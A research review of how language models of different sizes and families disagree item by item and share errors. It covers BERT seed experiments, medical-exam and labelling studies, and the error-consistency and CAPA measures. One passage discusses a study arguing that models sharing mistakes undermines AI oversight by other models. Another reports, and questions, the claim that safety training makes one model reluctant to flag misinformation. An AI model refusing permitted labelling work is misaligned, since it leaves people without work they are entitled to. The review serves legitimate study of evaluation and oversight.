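In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) ran the best-controlled experiment of this kind. They trained five sizes of BERT, an early language model that developers fine-tune on labelled examples to make a classifier. They did all the training themselves, so the models differed little except in the number and width of their layers. The largest, LARGE, has about 340 million parameters, slightly more than half as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard model.

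For each size, the researchers pretrained ten copies with different random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each of three tasks, giving 50 models per size for each task. Their main results are for MNLI, a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

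Comparing only one model of each size would have given a misleading estimate of how often the larger size does worse, because models of the same size also disagree with each other. When one LARGE model was compared with one BASE model, the next size down, only LARGE was right on 7% of items and only BASE was right on 4.5%. But two BASE models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different labels on about 8% of items, although their overall accuracies were only 0.1 points apart. Each was therefore right where the other was wrong on up to 4% of items by chance, so chance could explain most of the 4.5%. Two BASE models with separate pretraining differed on 10.6% of items.

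Zhong and colleagues therefore measured each model size's accuracy on an item as the share of the 50 models of that size that got it right. If 45 of the MINI models (the smallest size) and 30 of the LARGE models (the largest) get an item right, accuracy on that item falls from 90% to 60%, a drop of 30 percentage points.

Even 50 models leave some noise, and across a whole dataset some items will show a fall by chance. To count these false discoveries, the team made a random baseline out of mixed groups. Group A held five of the ten small pretrained models and five of the ten large ones, and group B held the rest. Both groups have the same make-up, so any difference between them on an item is noise. Let R(t) be the share of items on which the large models fall short of the small ones by at least t, and M(t) the share on which one mixed group falls short of the other by at least t. Then, on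 average,

share of items on which the larger size is truly worse ≥ R(t) − M(t).

If the larger size is truly as good or better on an item, a shortfall of t is at least as likely between the mixed groups as between the two sizes, because any true advantage of the larger size makes a shortfall less likely. On average, M(t) is therefore at least as large as the share of false discoveries in R(t). Whatever remains after subtracting M(t) from R(t) must come from items on which the larger size is truly worse.

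With the threshold t set at 40 points, LARGE was less accurate than MINI by at least that much on 4.22% of items, and the mixed groups differed by that much on 0.35%. LARGE was therefore worse on at least 3.9% of items, although it was 10 points more accurate overall. The researchers merged the five fine-tuned versions of each pretrained model into one, because versions that share their pretraining are not independent. Treating all 50 versions as independent raises the bound to 6%. With the versions merged, the bound for LARGE against BASE, which are about 2 points apart in accuracy, is 1.2%.

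The larger models might only have looked worse because the reference labels were wrong. To check this, the first author read 100 items for each task. About half came from the extreme cases, where MINI was almost always right and LARGE almost always wrong, and the others came from the rest of the dataset. The first author did not know which group each item came from.

| Task | Label correct, extreme cases | Label correct, other items |
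|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 66% | 86% |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 55% | 88% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 60% | 87% |

Most of the remaining labels were debatable or hard to decide, and at most 10% in any group were plainly wrong. Bad labels explain part of the effect, but more than half of the extreme cases had correct labels. After an adjustment for wrong labels, there were still more extreme cases than the mixed groups produced by chance. A second author repeated the exercise and got the same qualitative result. Neither author could find a pattern in the correctly labelled items that LARGE got wrong.

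The larger models were also no more repeatable. When only the fine-tuning seed changed, two MINI models differed on 7.2% of items and two LARGE models on 8.6%, even though LARGE made far fewer mistakes. This variation is separate from the variation between runs of one finished model, so running a released model twice does not reveal it.

### Medical questions

Repeating this experiment with current models would be very expensive. *Pythia* (2023) trained one copy of each model in a suite of research models of different sizes, because using 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million by its own estimate. Most comparisons since then have used company-released models, with a single copy of each.

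Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers. All the models had the same prompt and a temperature of 0. The larger model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on average, but the gap depended on the kind of question. It was 13.4 points on MedBullets (a set of difficult patient cases), 10.8 on Indian entrance exams and 8.8 on the US licensing exam. It was only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion (yes, no or maybe).

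In one pair, the smaller model scored higher on PubMedQA. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.8% and the larger V4 Pro 76.0%, a difference of nine questions out of 500. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the smaller model is better at the task. It does suggest that size helps less when the prompt contains the passage needed for the answer, though debatable answers may also keep the scores close. The best score on PubMedQA, 81.6%, was barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023.

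Nananukul and Kejriwal write that pairing models by provider holds "training recipe and data roughly constant". The release dates make this doubtful for several pairs. Because OpenAI and Qwen do not disclose the size of their larger models, the researchers also tested a substitute of known size for each.

| Smaller and larger model | Lead of the larger (points) | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
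| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7 | 9 months |
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.9 | 11 months |
| GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B (substitute) | 6.1 | Same month |
| Ministral 8B and Mistral Large 3 | 10.4 | Same month |
| MedGemma 4B and 27B | 6.6 | Same month |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.7 Plus | 5.5 | 3 months |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.5 35B (substitute) | 1.4 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | 0.0 | Same month |

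With the two substitutes in place, the average lead falls from 8.7 to 7.2 points. The lead averages 5.8 points for the four pairs whose models were released in the same month, and 11.7 for the three whose models were released at least three months apart. With so few pairs this is only suggestive, but part of the 8.7-point lead probably comes from newer training rather than size.

Two models can have the same overall accuracy and still answer individual questions differently, as DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash show. Each answered 2,671 of the 3,076 questions correctly. On the 2,576 questions outside PubMedQA, V4 Pro got nine more right than V4 Flash. Only V4 Pro was right on 90 of these questions, so only V4 Flash was right on about 81. The models therefore gave different answers to at least 171 questions, or 6.6%. Both were wrong on about 204 others, where they may have chosen different wrong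 options, so the total disagreement is between 6.6% and 14.6%. An unknown share of this disagreement is noise between runs.

V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, less than a fifth of V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion. On these tests it got as many questions right as V4 Pro, though not all the same ones. The researchers attribute the small gap to V4 Flash being a faster variant and not a much smaller model, which is inconsistent with the parameter counts they list.

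Errors in the answer key account for some of the disputed questions. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the key for the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. A second review confirmed 60 flags, mostly because the question was ambiguous or another answer was equally defensible. The review confirmed no flags among 60 questions that all twelve models in the main comparison had answered correctly. With every flagged question removed, V4 Flash moves ahead of V4 Pro by 0.3 points. No clinician has checked these verdicts, but they show that a ranking this close can depend on the quality of the key.

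The gap between larger and smaller models also depends on the answer format. When the researchers withheld the answer options and had a judge grade the free-text answers, the larger models' average lead on the 2,576 questions grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, with an increase in all six pairs. The options evidently help a small model match a large one, so two models may agree more often when they pick from a list than when they write their own answers.

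### Misinformation on Reddit

Changing the wording of the labels can reverse which of two models does better. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 900 Reddit comments about three false or misleading claims: that one couple owns nearly all of California's water, that Donald Trump told people to drink bleach, and that a deported man's tattoos proved gang membership. Human annotators had sorted the comments into those that show belief in the claim, those that correct it, and all others. Two annotators agreed on 83% of comments, with a kappa of 0.75.

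The researchers ran each model with two sets of labels. The generic set was "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary". The specific set had six labels for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water claim, and the researchers mapped these back to the three generic categories. The scores below are F1 averaged over the three categories, on a scale from 0 to 1.

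| Claim | Haiku 4.5, generic | Sonnet 4.6, generic | Haiku 4.5, specific | Sonnet 4.6, specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Bleach | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tattoos | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku scored higher than the more expensive Claude Sonnet on all three claims when the labels were generic, but lower on all three when they were specific. Sonnet's low score with generic labels came mostly from the belief category, where its F1 was 0.17 against Haiku's 0.34, although it was clearly able to sort the comments better than that.

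Lee and colleagues blame safety training, which they think makes Sonnet reluctant to accuse a commenter of spreading misinformation. They cite its refusals as evidence, but it refused only 5 of the 900 comments. Another possible explanation is how the comments were labelled. The annotators' guide counts anger at billionaires as belief in the water claim, and ridicule and political humour as belief in the bleach claim. The prompt contained neither this guide nor the claim. A model that takes "spreads misinformation" literally would not apply it to an angry joke, and would be marked wrong. When "outrage" was available as a label for the water claim, the two models scored almost the same on belief, with 0.73 for Haiku and 0.72 for Sonnet.

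Three Llama models improved with size on the generic labels, from 0.36 at 3 billion parameters to 0.42 at 8 billion and 0.46 at 70 billion. But on the water claim with specific labels, the 8-billion model scored higher than the 70-billion one, 0.53 to 0.43. The three models also differ in version, and the largest ran in a compressed 4-bit form.

At least six of the seven prompted models gave the same label on only a quarter of the comments, but the F1 scores do not show how often Haiku and Sonnet gave different labels.

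### Financial news

Small models did even better in the financial news study by Megahed and colleagues. The cheaper or smaller model matched the reference labels more often in six of the seven pairs. Gemma 3 1B had the highest accuracy of all, at 88%, compared with 82% for Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.2 1B scored 86%, and the 3B version scored 76%. The larger model led only in the DeepSeek-R1 pair, by 83% to 78%.

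Part of the Llama gap arises because the study counted invalid replies as errors, and 6.1% of the 3B model's replies were invalid, compared with 0.8% of the 1B model's. Among valid replies, accuracy is about 81% for the 3B model and 87% for the 1B model, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to roughly 6.

The reference labels are a bigger problem. They come from a news service that searches each article's title and subtitle for keywords, whereas the models were given the whole article and had to predict its effect on the next day's share price. A larger model that correctly picks up bad news deep in an article with a positive headline would be marked wrong. The results can't show whether this happened. Every model was close to chance when tested against actual price movements, so that test can't separate them either. The study does show that the small models matched the keyword-based labels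 more closely.

As in the moderation example, the accuracies put only loose limits on agreement. GPT-4o matched 79% of the reference labels and GPT-4o mini 82%. If nearly all replies are valid, the two models could agree on between 61% and 97% of articles. For one pair, the label counts set a tighter limit. Command R+ labeled 55.6% of articles negative and the smaller Command R7B 44.3%, so they must have differed on at least 11%. Their 8-point accuracy gap alone would have suggested a minimum of 8%.

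### Texts with no right answer

When a task has no correct answer, accuracy can't explain why models differ. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to interpret 15 invented psychotherapy cases, 30 times each, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.4. The models wrote several hundred words in Spanish instead of choosing a label. The researchers turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far each model's texts were, on average, from the other models' texts.

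Across four pairs of small and large models, neither size was consistently further from the consensus. The smaller model was further away in the Claude and Mistral pairs, and the larger one in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs. Each difference was larger than resampling the runs could explain, but all were small, ranging from 0.002 to 0.012. By comparison, the average distances of the 16 models ranged from 0.082 to 0.118.

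A model's distance from the consensus also depends on which other models are in the group. In an earlier test with three models, GPT-4o was usually the outlier on 13 of the 15 cases, but among 16 models it was usually the outlier on two. Distance from a group is therefore a poor measure of how size affects a model. It also doesn't show how much sibling models agree, since two models can be equally far from the average in different directions.

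Texts by the same model varied considerably here too. On a measure that counts near-duplicates as one text, 16 texts by 16 different models counted as 1.69 distinct texts, and 16 texts by a single model counted as 1.43.

### Agreement within a family, item by item

These studies mostly compare average scores. Where two sizes from one family can be compared item by item, disagreement varies greatly with the task. The depression figures below come from Lin's study of interview ratings.

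| Task | Models | Share of items with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 7% to 15% |
| Sentence inference | BERT BASE and LARGE | At least 11.5% |
| Depression screening | Sizes of Qwen2.5 | 21% to 25% |
| Depression screening | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 73% |

Disagreement is lowest on tasks where most items have a clear answer and both models are usually right. Depression screening requires a cut-off on a scale, and the two Llama models use very different cut-offs. The BERT figure is barely above the 10.6% disagreement between two separately pretrained copies of BASE, so most of the apparent effect of size in that row is training noise.

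*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) recorded which claims from a document each model kept in its summary. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was not consistently higher within model families than across them.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models of up to 10 billion parameters did better than models of 70 billion or more on 115 of the 1,485 problems tested (7.7%), by 28 points on average. The gap favours small models on all 115 because the problems were selected that way, so this consistency is not evidence of a systematic effect, although the paper treats it as such. The selection also inflates the average gap, because it favours problems on which small models were lucky. The 7.7% can't be compared with Zhong and colleagues' 4% without a control such as the mixed groups they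 used.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) provides some evidence on which kinds of text favour larger or smaller models. It compared how well models of 7 and 13 billion parameters predict text, in the Llama and OLMo families. The larger models did better on more kinds of text, including dialect and non-standard spelling, which are common in social media posts. The smaller Llama model was better at predicting runs of tabs in stories, which is unlikely to matter for most labelling.

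Models from one family can also agree on a label for different reasons. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found that they relied on different words in the same input, including in an example that all three labelled correctly. Their calibration also differed, and which size was better calibrated depended on the task. The 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error was 88% lower than the 70-billion-parameter model's on sentence inference, but 180% higher on detecting paraphrases, where the largest model was almost perfectly calibrated.

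### Why released siblings are not a clean test of size

The differences between larger and smaller models often don't point the same way in every family, which suggests that size alone doesn't cause them. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models draw the inferences that people draw from words like "some". Accuracy generally rose with size among Flan-T5 models but not among Qwen models. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), larger judges usually agree better with reference labels than smaller judges in the same family, but not in the Mistral and Command R families when the answers compared respond to the same post. Something besides size must differ between families, and it may also differ between models in the same family.

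Differences between a small and a large model's results may partly reflect training data rather than size. A developer may train the small model on more text relative to its size, on a different mix of data, or on data up to a later date, and often publishes few details. Post-training may also differ between the two models, and it can change both calibration and ranking.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model learns to copy those outputs, probably including some of the mistakes, so the two models may agree more than their sizes would suggest. Megahed and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 1.5B as a distilled model. If one family's small model is distilled and another's is not, comparing agreement in the two families partly measures the effect of the training method.

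"Larger" can be ambiguous because many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen 3.5 35B has almost four times as many parameters as Qwen 3.5 9B but uses only 3 billion per token, while the 9B model uses all 9 billion. In the medical study, the 35B model, with reasoning off, led the 9B model by 1.4 points when the 9B model reasoned before answering and by 4.3 points when it did not. Turning off the 9B model's reasoning therefore widened the gap by 2.9 points, which is more than the original gap.

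Even if a company trained two sizes in exactly the same way, it would normally release only one copy of each, so a comparison could not show how much of their disagreement came from size and how much from variation between training runs. In the BERT experiment, retraining alone changed about one label in ten. Large current models may be more or less stable, but if their figure is anywhere near that, two separately trained copies of one model might disagree as much as the two DeepSeek models did (7% to 15%).

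More pretrained copies of each model size would help, and fewer than 50 would be enough. Zhong and colleagues found that, for every pair of sizes they tried, their method needed only two copies per size to detect items on which the larger size was worse. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, so researchers can now apply the method to models that generate text.

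## Surveys of many released models

Released models are poorly suited to testing the effect of model size, but there are hundreds of them, and public leaderboards keep each model's answer to every question. Two research teams used these records to measure how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for features that make two models more likely to share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more capable models share more mistakes. Both teams went on to run experiments with models as judges.

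### Measuring shared errors

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models make independent errors, both will be right on 81% of questions when each is 90% accurate, and on 25% when each is 50% accurate. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, the two models' accuracies and whether they came from the same company accounted for 87% of the variation in how often pairs agreed. Surveys therefore look only at errors or correct for accuracy.

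The simplest measure is error agreement, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so error agreement is always 100% and is useless for the moderation example. Error agreement also doesn't measure how often the models are wrong together. If two models make 100 mistakes each but are both wrong on only two questions, their error agreement is 100% as long as they give the same wrong answer to each of those two.

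Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, does measure how far the mistakes overlap. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

error consistency = (Co − Ce) / (1 − Ce).

Co is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. Ce is the share expected if their errors were independent, which is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) for accuracies a₁ and a₂. For the two moderation models, Co is 0.86 and Ce is 0.74, so error consistency is 0.12/0.26, or 0.46. It could not be higher than 0.62, because the small model makes twice as many mistakes as the large one, so at least half of its mistakes are on items the large model gets right. With more than two options, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match.

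Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to distinguish between wrong answers and to use the models' probabilities. The formula is again (Co − Ce) / (1 − Ce), but both terms change. Co becomes the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. For one question with options A, B, C and D, this is

p₁(A)p₂(A) + p₁(B)p₂(B) + p₁(C)p₂(C) + p₁(D)p₂(D),

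and Co is the average over all questions. For Ce, let m₁ and m₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. CAPA assumes that independent models would spread the rest evenly over the wrong options, so with n options per question,

Ce = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (n − 1).

Here is an example with two questions, where A is the correct answer to both.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
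|---|---|---|
| **Question 1** | A 0.7, B 0.1, C 0.1, D 0.1 | A 0.6, B 0.2, C 0.1, D 0.1 |
| **Question 2** | A 0.1, B 0.7, C 0.1, D 0.1 | A 0.2, B 0.6, C 0.1, D 0.1 |

The chance of a match is 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.46 on question 1 and also 0.46 on question 2, so Co is 0.46. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.4, so Ce is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 / 3 = 0.28. CAPA is then 0.18/0.72, or 0.25. If model 2 preferred C to B on question 2, with the same probability of 0.6, Co would fall to 0.31 and CAPA to 0.04. Error consistency would be 1 in both cases, since both models are right on question 1 and wrong on question 2.

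CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. Model 1's CAPA with an exact copy of itself is only 0.33, and it would approach 1 only if the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Two models can therefore appear to grow more alike just by becoming more confident. A simpler version of CAPA avoids this by giving a probability of 1 to each model's chosen answer and 0 to the others. With two labels, this version is the same as error consistency.

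*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that on two-label tasks, CAPA also combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. Two moderation models that miss mostly the same posts but raise mostly different false alarms could have the same CAPA as two that raise mostly the same false alarms but miss mostly different posts.

### Which models share errors

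Kim and colleagues took answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers models that anyone can download, provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which also covers closed models, provided answers from 71 models by 15 companies to 14,042 four-option questions. These questions came from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects.

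When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HELM, the figures were 60% and 33%. Agreement was above the random level for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM. A few pairs made almost identical errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

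The team then used regression to estimate how error agreement varies with the features of a pair. The table shows how many percentage points agreement changes with each feature when the others stay the same. The accuracy rows combine the coefficients for each model and for the two together.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not included |
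| Size gap one standard deviation wider | −2.2 | Not included |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| One model above and one below by that much | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Both models below by that much | −0.4 | −8.3 |

Pairs of accurate models share the most errors on both leaderboards. The difference in size between two models matters more than the size of either one. Once accuracy and the other features are included, a model's own size has a coefficient of only about 0.1 points, so large models don't share more errors just because they are large.

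These coefficients give a rough estimate of error agreement between a small and a large model. The regression predicts about 35% for two models from different companies with different architectures, if their size gap is one standard deviation wider than average and their accuracies are one standard deviation above and below average. This compares with 40% for a typical pair from different companies. If the two models shared a company and architecture, the prediction would rise to about 50%, meaning they would give the same wrong answer to about half of the questions they both get wrong. Random picking would give 13% on this test.

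The features explain only 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM, so any one pair may differ a lot from the prediction. The published standard errors are also too small, because they were calculated as if the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs were independent, although each model appears in 348 of them.

The third dataset is closer to ordinary labelling work. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. They rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and subtracted these ratings from each model's ratings to get its errors. For two typical models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

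This figure probably overstates how similar the models' errors are. The researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so a mistake in the human rating shows up as an error by both. If the human ratings were as noisy as each model's, two models with unrelated errors would still have measured errors with a correlation of 0.5.

### More capable models

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, from Pythia 160M to Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the other models in its group. They left out pairs of models from the same developer, because one might have been trained from the other. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test sets, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options) and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks).

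The rise appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where the results were noisier because each task had at most 250 questions. It also appeared with error consistency and with the version of CAPA that uses only the chosen answers, so growing confidence can't be the whole explanation. Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the models' probabilities without correcting for accuracy, showed no clear trend, possibly because weak models tend to spread their probabilities evenly over the options and so look alike on this measure.

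Some of the rise is inevitable at the bottom of the range. A model that guesses can't reliably share mistakes with any other model, so its CAPA will be close to zero. Once models begin to answer systematically, their mistakes can be systematic too. Random variation between runs also lowers CAPA, since two models are less likely to share a mistake that one of them makes only half the time.

The trend was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers used similar instruction data. But this comparison used the version of CAPA that depends on models' confidence, and post-training often makes models more confident, so some of the difference may come from higher confidence rather than shared mistakes.

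### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Suppose two models are always right on the easiest 80% of questions and right half the time, independently, on the other 20%. Each has an accuracy of 90%, and both are wrong on 5% of questions. The formula for error consistency treats every question as equally hard, so the expected rate of shared errors is only 1%, and the models' error consistency is 0.44. CAPA also treats every question as equally hard.

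Question difficulty seems fairly stable across models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of MMLU questions separately for 99 early models and 606 later ones, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83.

Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem, because good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. The same audit used an earlier re-check of MMLU, which had flagged label errors in 374 of 5,984 questions, or 6.25%. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key, and that two models with independent errors each answer 90% of questions correctly. On the 940 questions with correct keys, both models are wrong on about 9 and give the same wrong answer to 3. On the other 60, both are marked wrong on about 56 and give the same answer to 49 of these, nearly always the right one. Their error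 agreement is therefore about 79%.

The effect is much smaller for weaker models, so wrong keys can create a trend with ability where none exists. These are the results for independent models when 6% of the keys are wrong:

| Questions each model really gets right | Error agreement | CAPA (chosen answers only) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 44% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 79% | 0.32 |

With a perfect key, every row would have an error agreement of 33% and a CAPA of 0. The example is close to a worst case, since some flagged questions probably have no single right answer for the models to agree on.

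Wrong answer keys probably explain little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the larger models they tested, was right on only 51% of a set of MMLU-Pro questions. At that accuracy, with ten options per question, a 6% rate of wrong keys would produce a CAPA of 0.03. Wrong keys alone are also unlikely to explain the 60% error agreement on HELM, unless most of the models there were far more than 70% accurate.

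*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how removing doubtful reference answers affected small models' error on numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. This result may not carry over to stronger models, because small models make so many mistakes that a few wrong reference answers matter little.

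Goel and colleagues ran their own check on difficulty, sorting questions by how many models answered them correctly and calculating CAPA at each level. CAPA was nearly constant, with a slight increase on the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not an important cause of the trend.

The check supports this conclusion only weakly. It averages over models of all abilities, so it doesn't show whether CAPA still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty. The slight increase is also on the hardest questions, where strong models make most of their remaining mistakes. A question with a wrong answer key also looks hard by this definition, because good models are marked wrong on it, so the check can't separate difficulty from label errors.

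The check also does not account for tempting wrong answers. If one wrong option looks much more plausible than the rest, models with nothing else in common will choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure and CAPA both treat all wrong answers alike.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) provides the best test of this objection. Tieman and Markou asked 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, instead of assuming that wrong answers spread evenly. Wrong answers from different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as CAPA assumes, so a good part of the apparent similarity in earlier surveys may come from tempting wrong options.

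Most pairs still seemed to share more wrong answers than this stricter baseline predicted. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is complete agreement on wrong answers, groups of pairs averaged between 0.09 and 0.17. But the baseline still assumes that a model's error rate is the same on every question, as Tieman and Markou note, so hard questions could account for some or all of the excess. The baseline may also remove too much, because if all 38 models had picked up the same misconception from their training text, it would count that misconception as a property of the question.

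Differences between pairs are better evidence that the models themselves matter. All the pairs answered the same questions, so difficult questions and wrong answer keys can't easily explain why some pairs share more mistakes than others. Tieman and Markou had the models respond to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts shared. Pairs with less shared structure gave fewer identical wrong answers on the benchmarks, after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. For error agreement alone it was −0.14.

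### What the surveys show about causes

More accurate models tend to be newer, and their developers may have trained them on more of the same web text, similar instruction data, or outputs from the same leading models. Any of these could make their mistakes more alike. A survey of released models can't show which of these causes shared errors, or whether greater ability itself does. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

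They made one small comparison of architectures, using Falcon3 Mamba 7B, which processes text differently from the transformer design that most language models use. Among base models, its CAPA was 0.06 with the Falcon3 transformer from the same developer, compared with 0.02 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.01 with Mistral 7B. This suggests that shared training matters more than shared architecture, though all the values are low. Kim and colleagues found a larger effect of architecture, but many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are modified copies of others, so two models with the same architecture may also have the same original training.

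Some shared errors are unrelated to what models know. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested 24 models and looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. The pattern followed the letter when Ali reordered the options, and it depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Two small models that both tend to choose A when unsure will give many of the same wrong answers without sharing any mistaken belief. Shuffling the options separately for each model would remove this kind of agreement.

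Models also make shared errors when they label texts. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) divided the number of documents that two models both misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. For the moderation models, this would be 80/220, or 36%, compared with 7% if their errors were independent. The overlaps in the study were far higher than independent errors would produce. RoBERTa, an older kind of model, overlapped less with the generative models, at 24% and 27% on two tasks. If the instructions define a category vaguely, they could lead all the models to the same mistake, much as a wrong answer key does.

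### Models from 2026

Both of the 2025 surveys cover models released by early 2025. Several newer studies use the correlation between two models' errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how it combines with the models' error rates, e₁ and e₂:

share both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)].

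The two moderation models have error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, and both are wrong on 0.08 of posts. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of posts. The correlation between their errors is therefore ρ = (0.08 − 0.02) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5.

Errors are still correlated among recent models, and the correlation is only slightly lower between models from different developers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1. On a mix of older tests, the error correlation averaged 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On MMLU-Pro, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

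Even a larger difference might not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 downloadable models assess true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to do the same. With one kind of classifier, the correlation of errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another kind of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The first term of the formula depends only on error rates, so a less similar model is no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

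Pairwise measures can also miss failures that all models share. When Chen gave 67 models 330 open-ended mathematics problems, every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. Some of the 17 may reflect errors in the answer key or the grading rather than real failures. The number of shared failures also depends on the answer format. Chen gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions. With answer options, at least one model got each question right, but without them there were ten that every model got wrong. When dozens of models choose from only a few options, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck.

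*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested the common sense of 12 models and found that the five pairs that failed together most often all came from the weaker models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash. This seems to contradict the trend that Goel and colleagues found, but the study did not correct for accuracy, and two models that fail often will also often fail together.

None of these newer studies groups models by accuracy and compares their adjusted similarity, as Goel and colleagues did, so they don't show whether the trend has continued. Anyone repeating the analysis with current models would first need to check the answer key for errors, because at 90% accuracy those errors alone could produce a large rise in CAPA.

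## Agreement among models compared with agreement with people

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers comparing exam results can separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers. In text coding, which means sorting texts into categories such as praise and criticism, the closest thing to an answer key is usually a set of human labels, and people also disagree with one another. Some researchers now use labels from large models instead.

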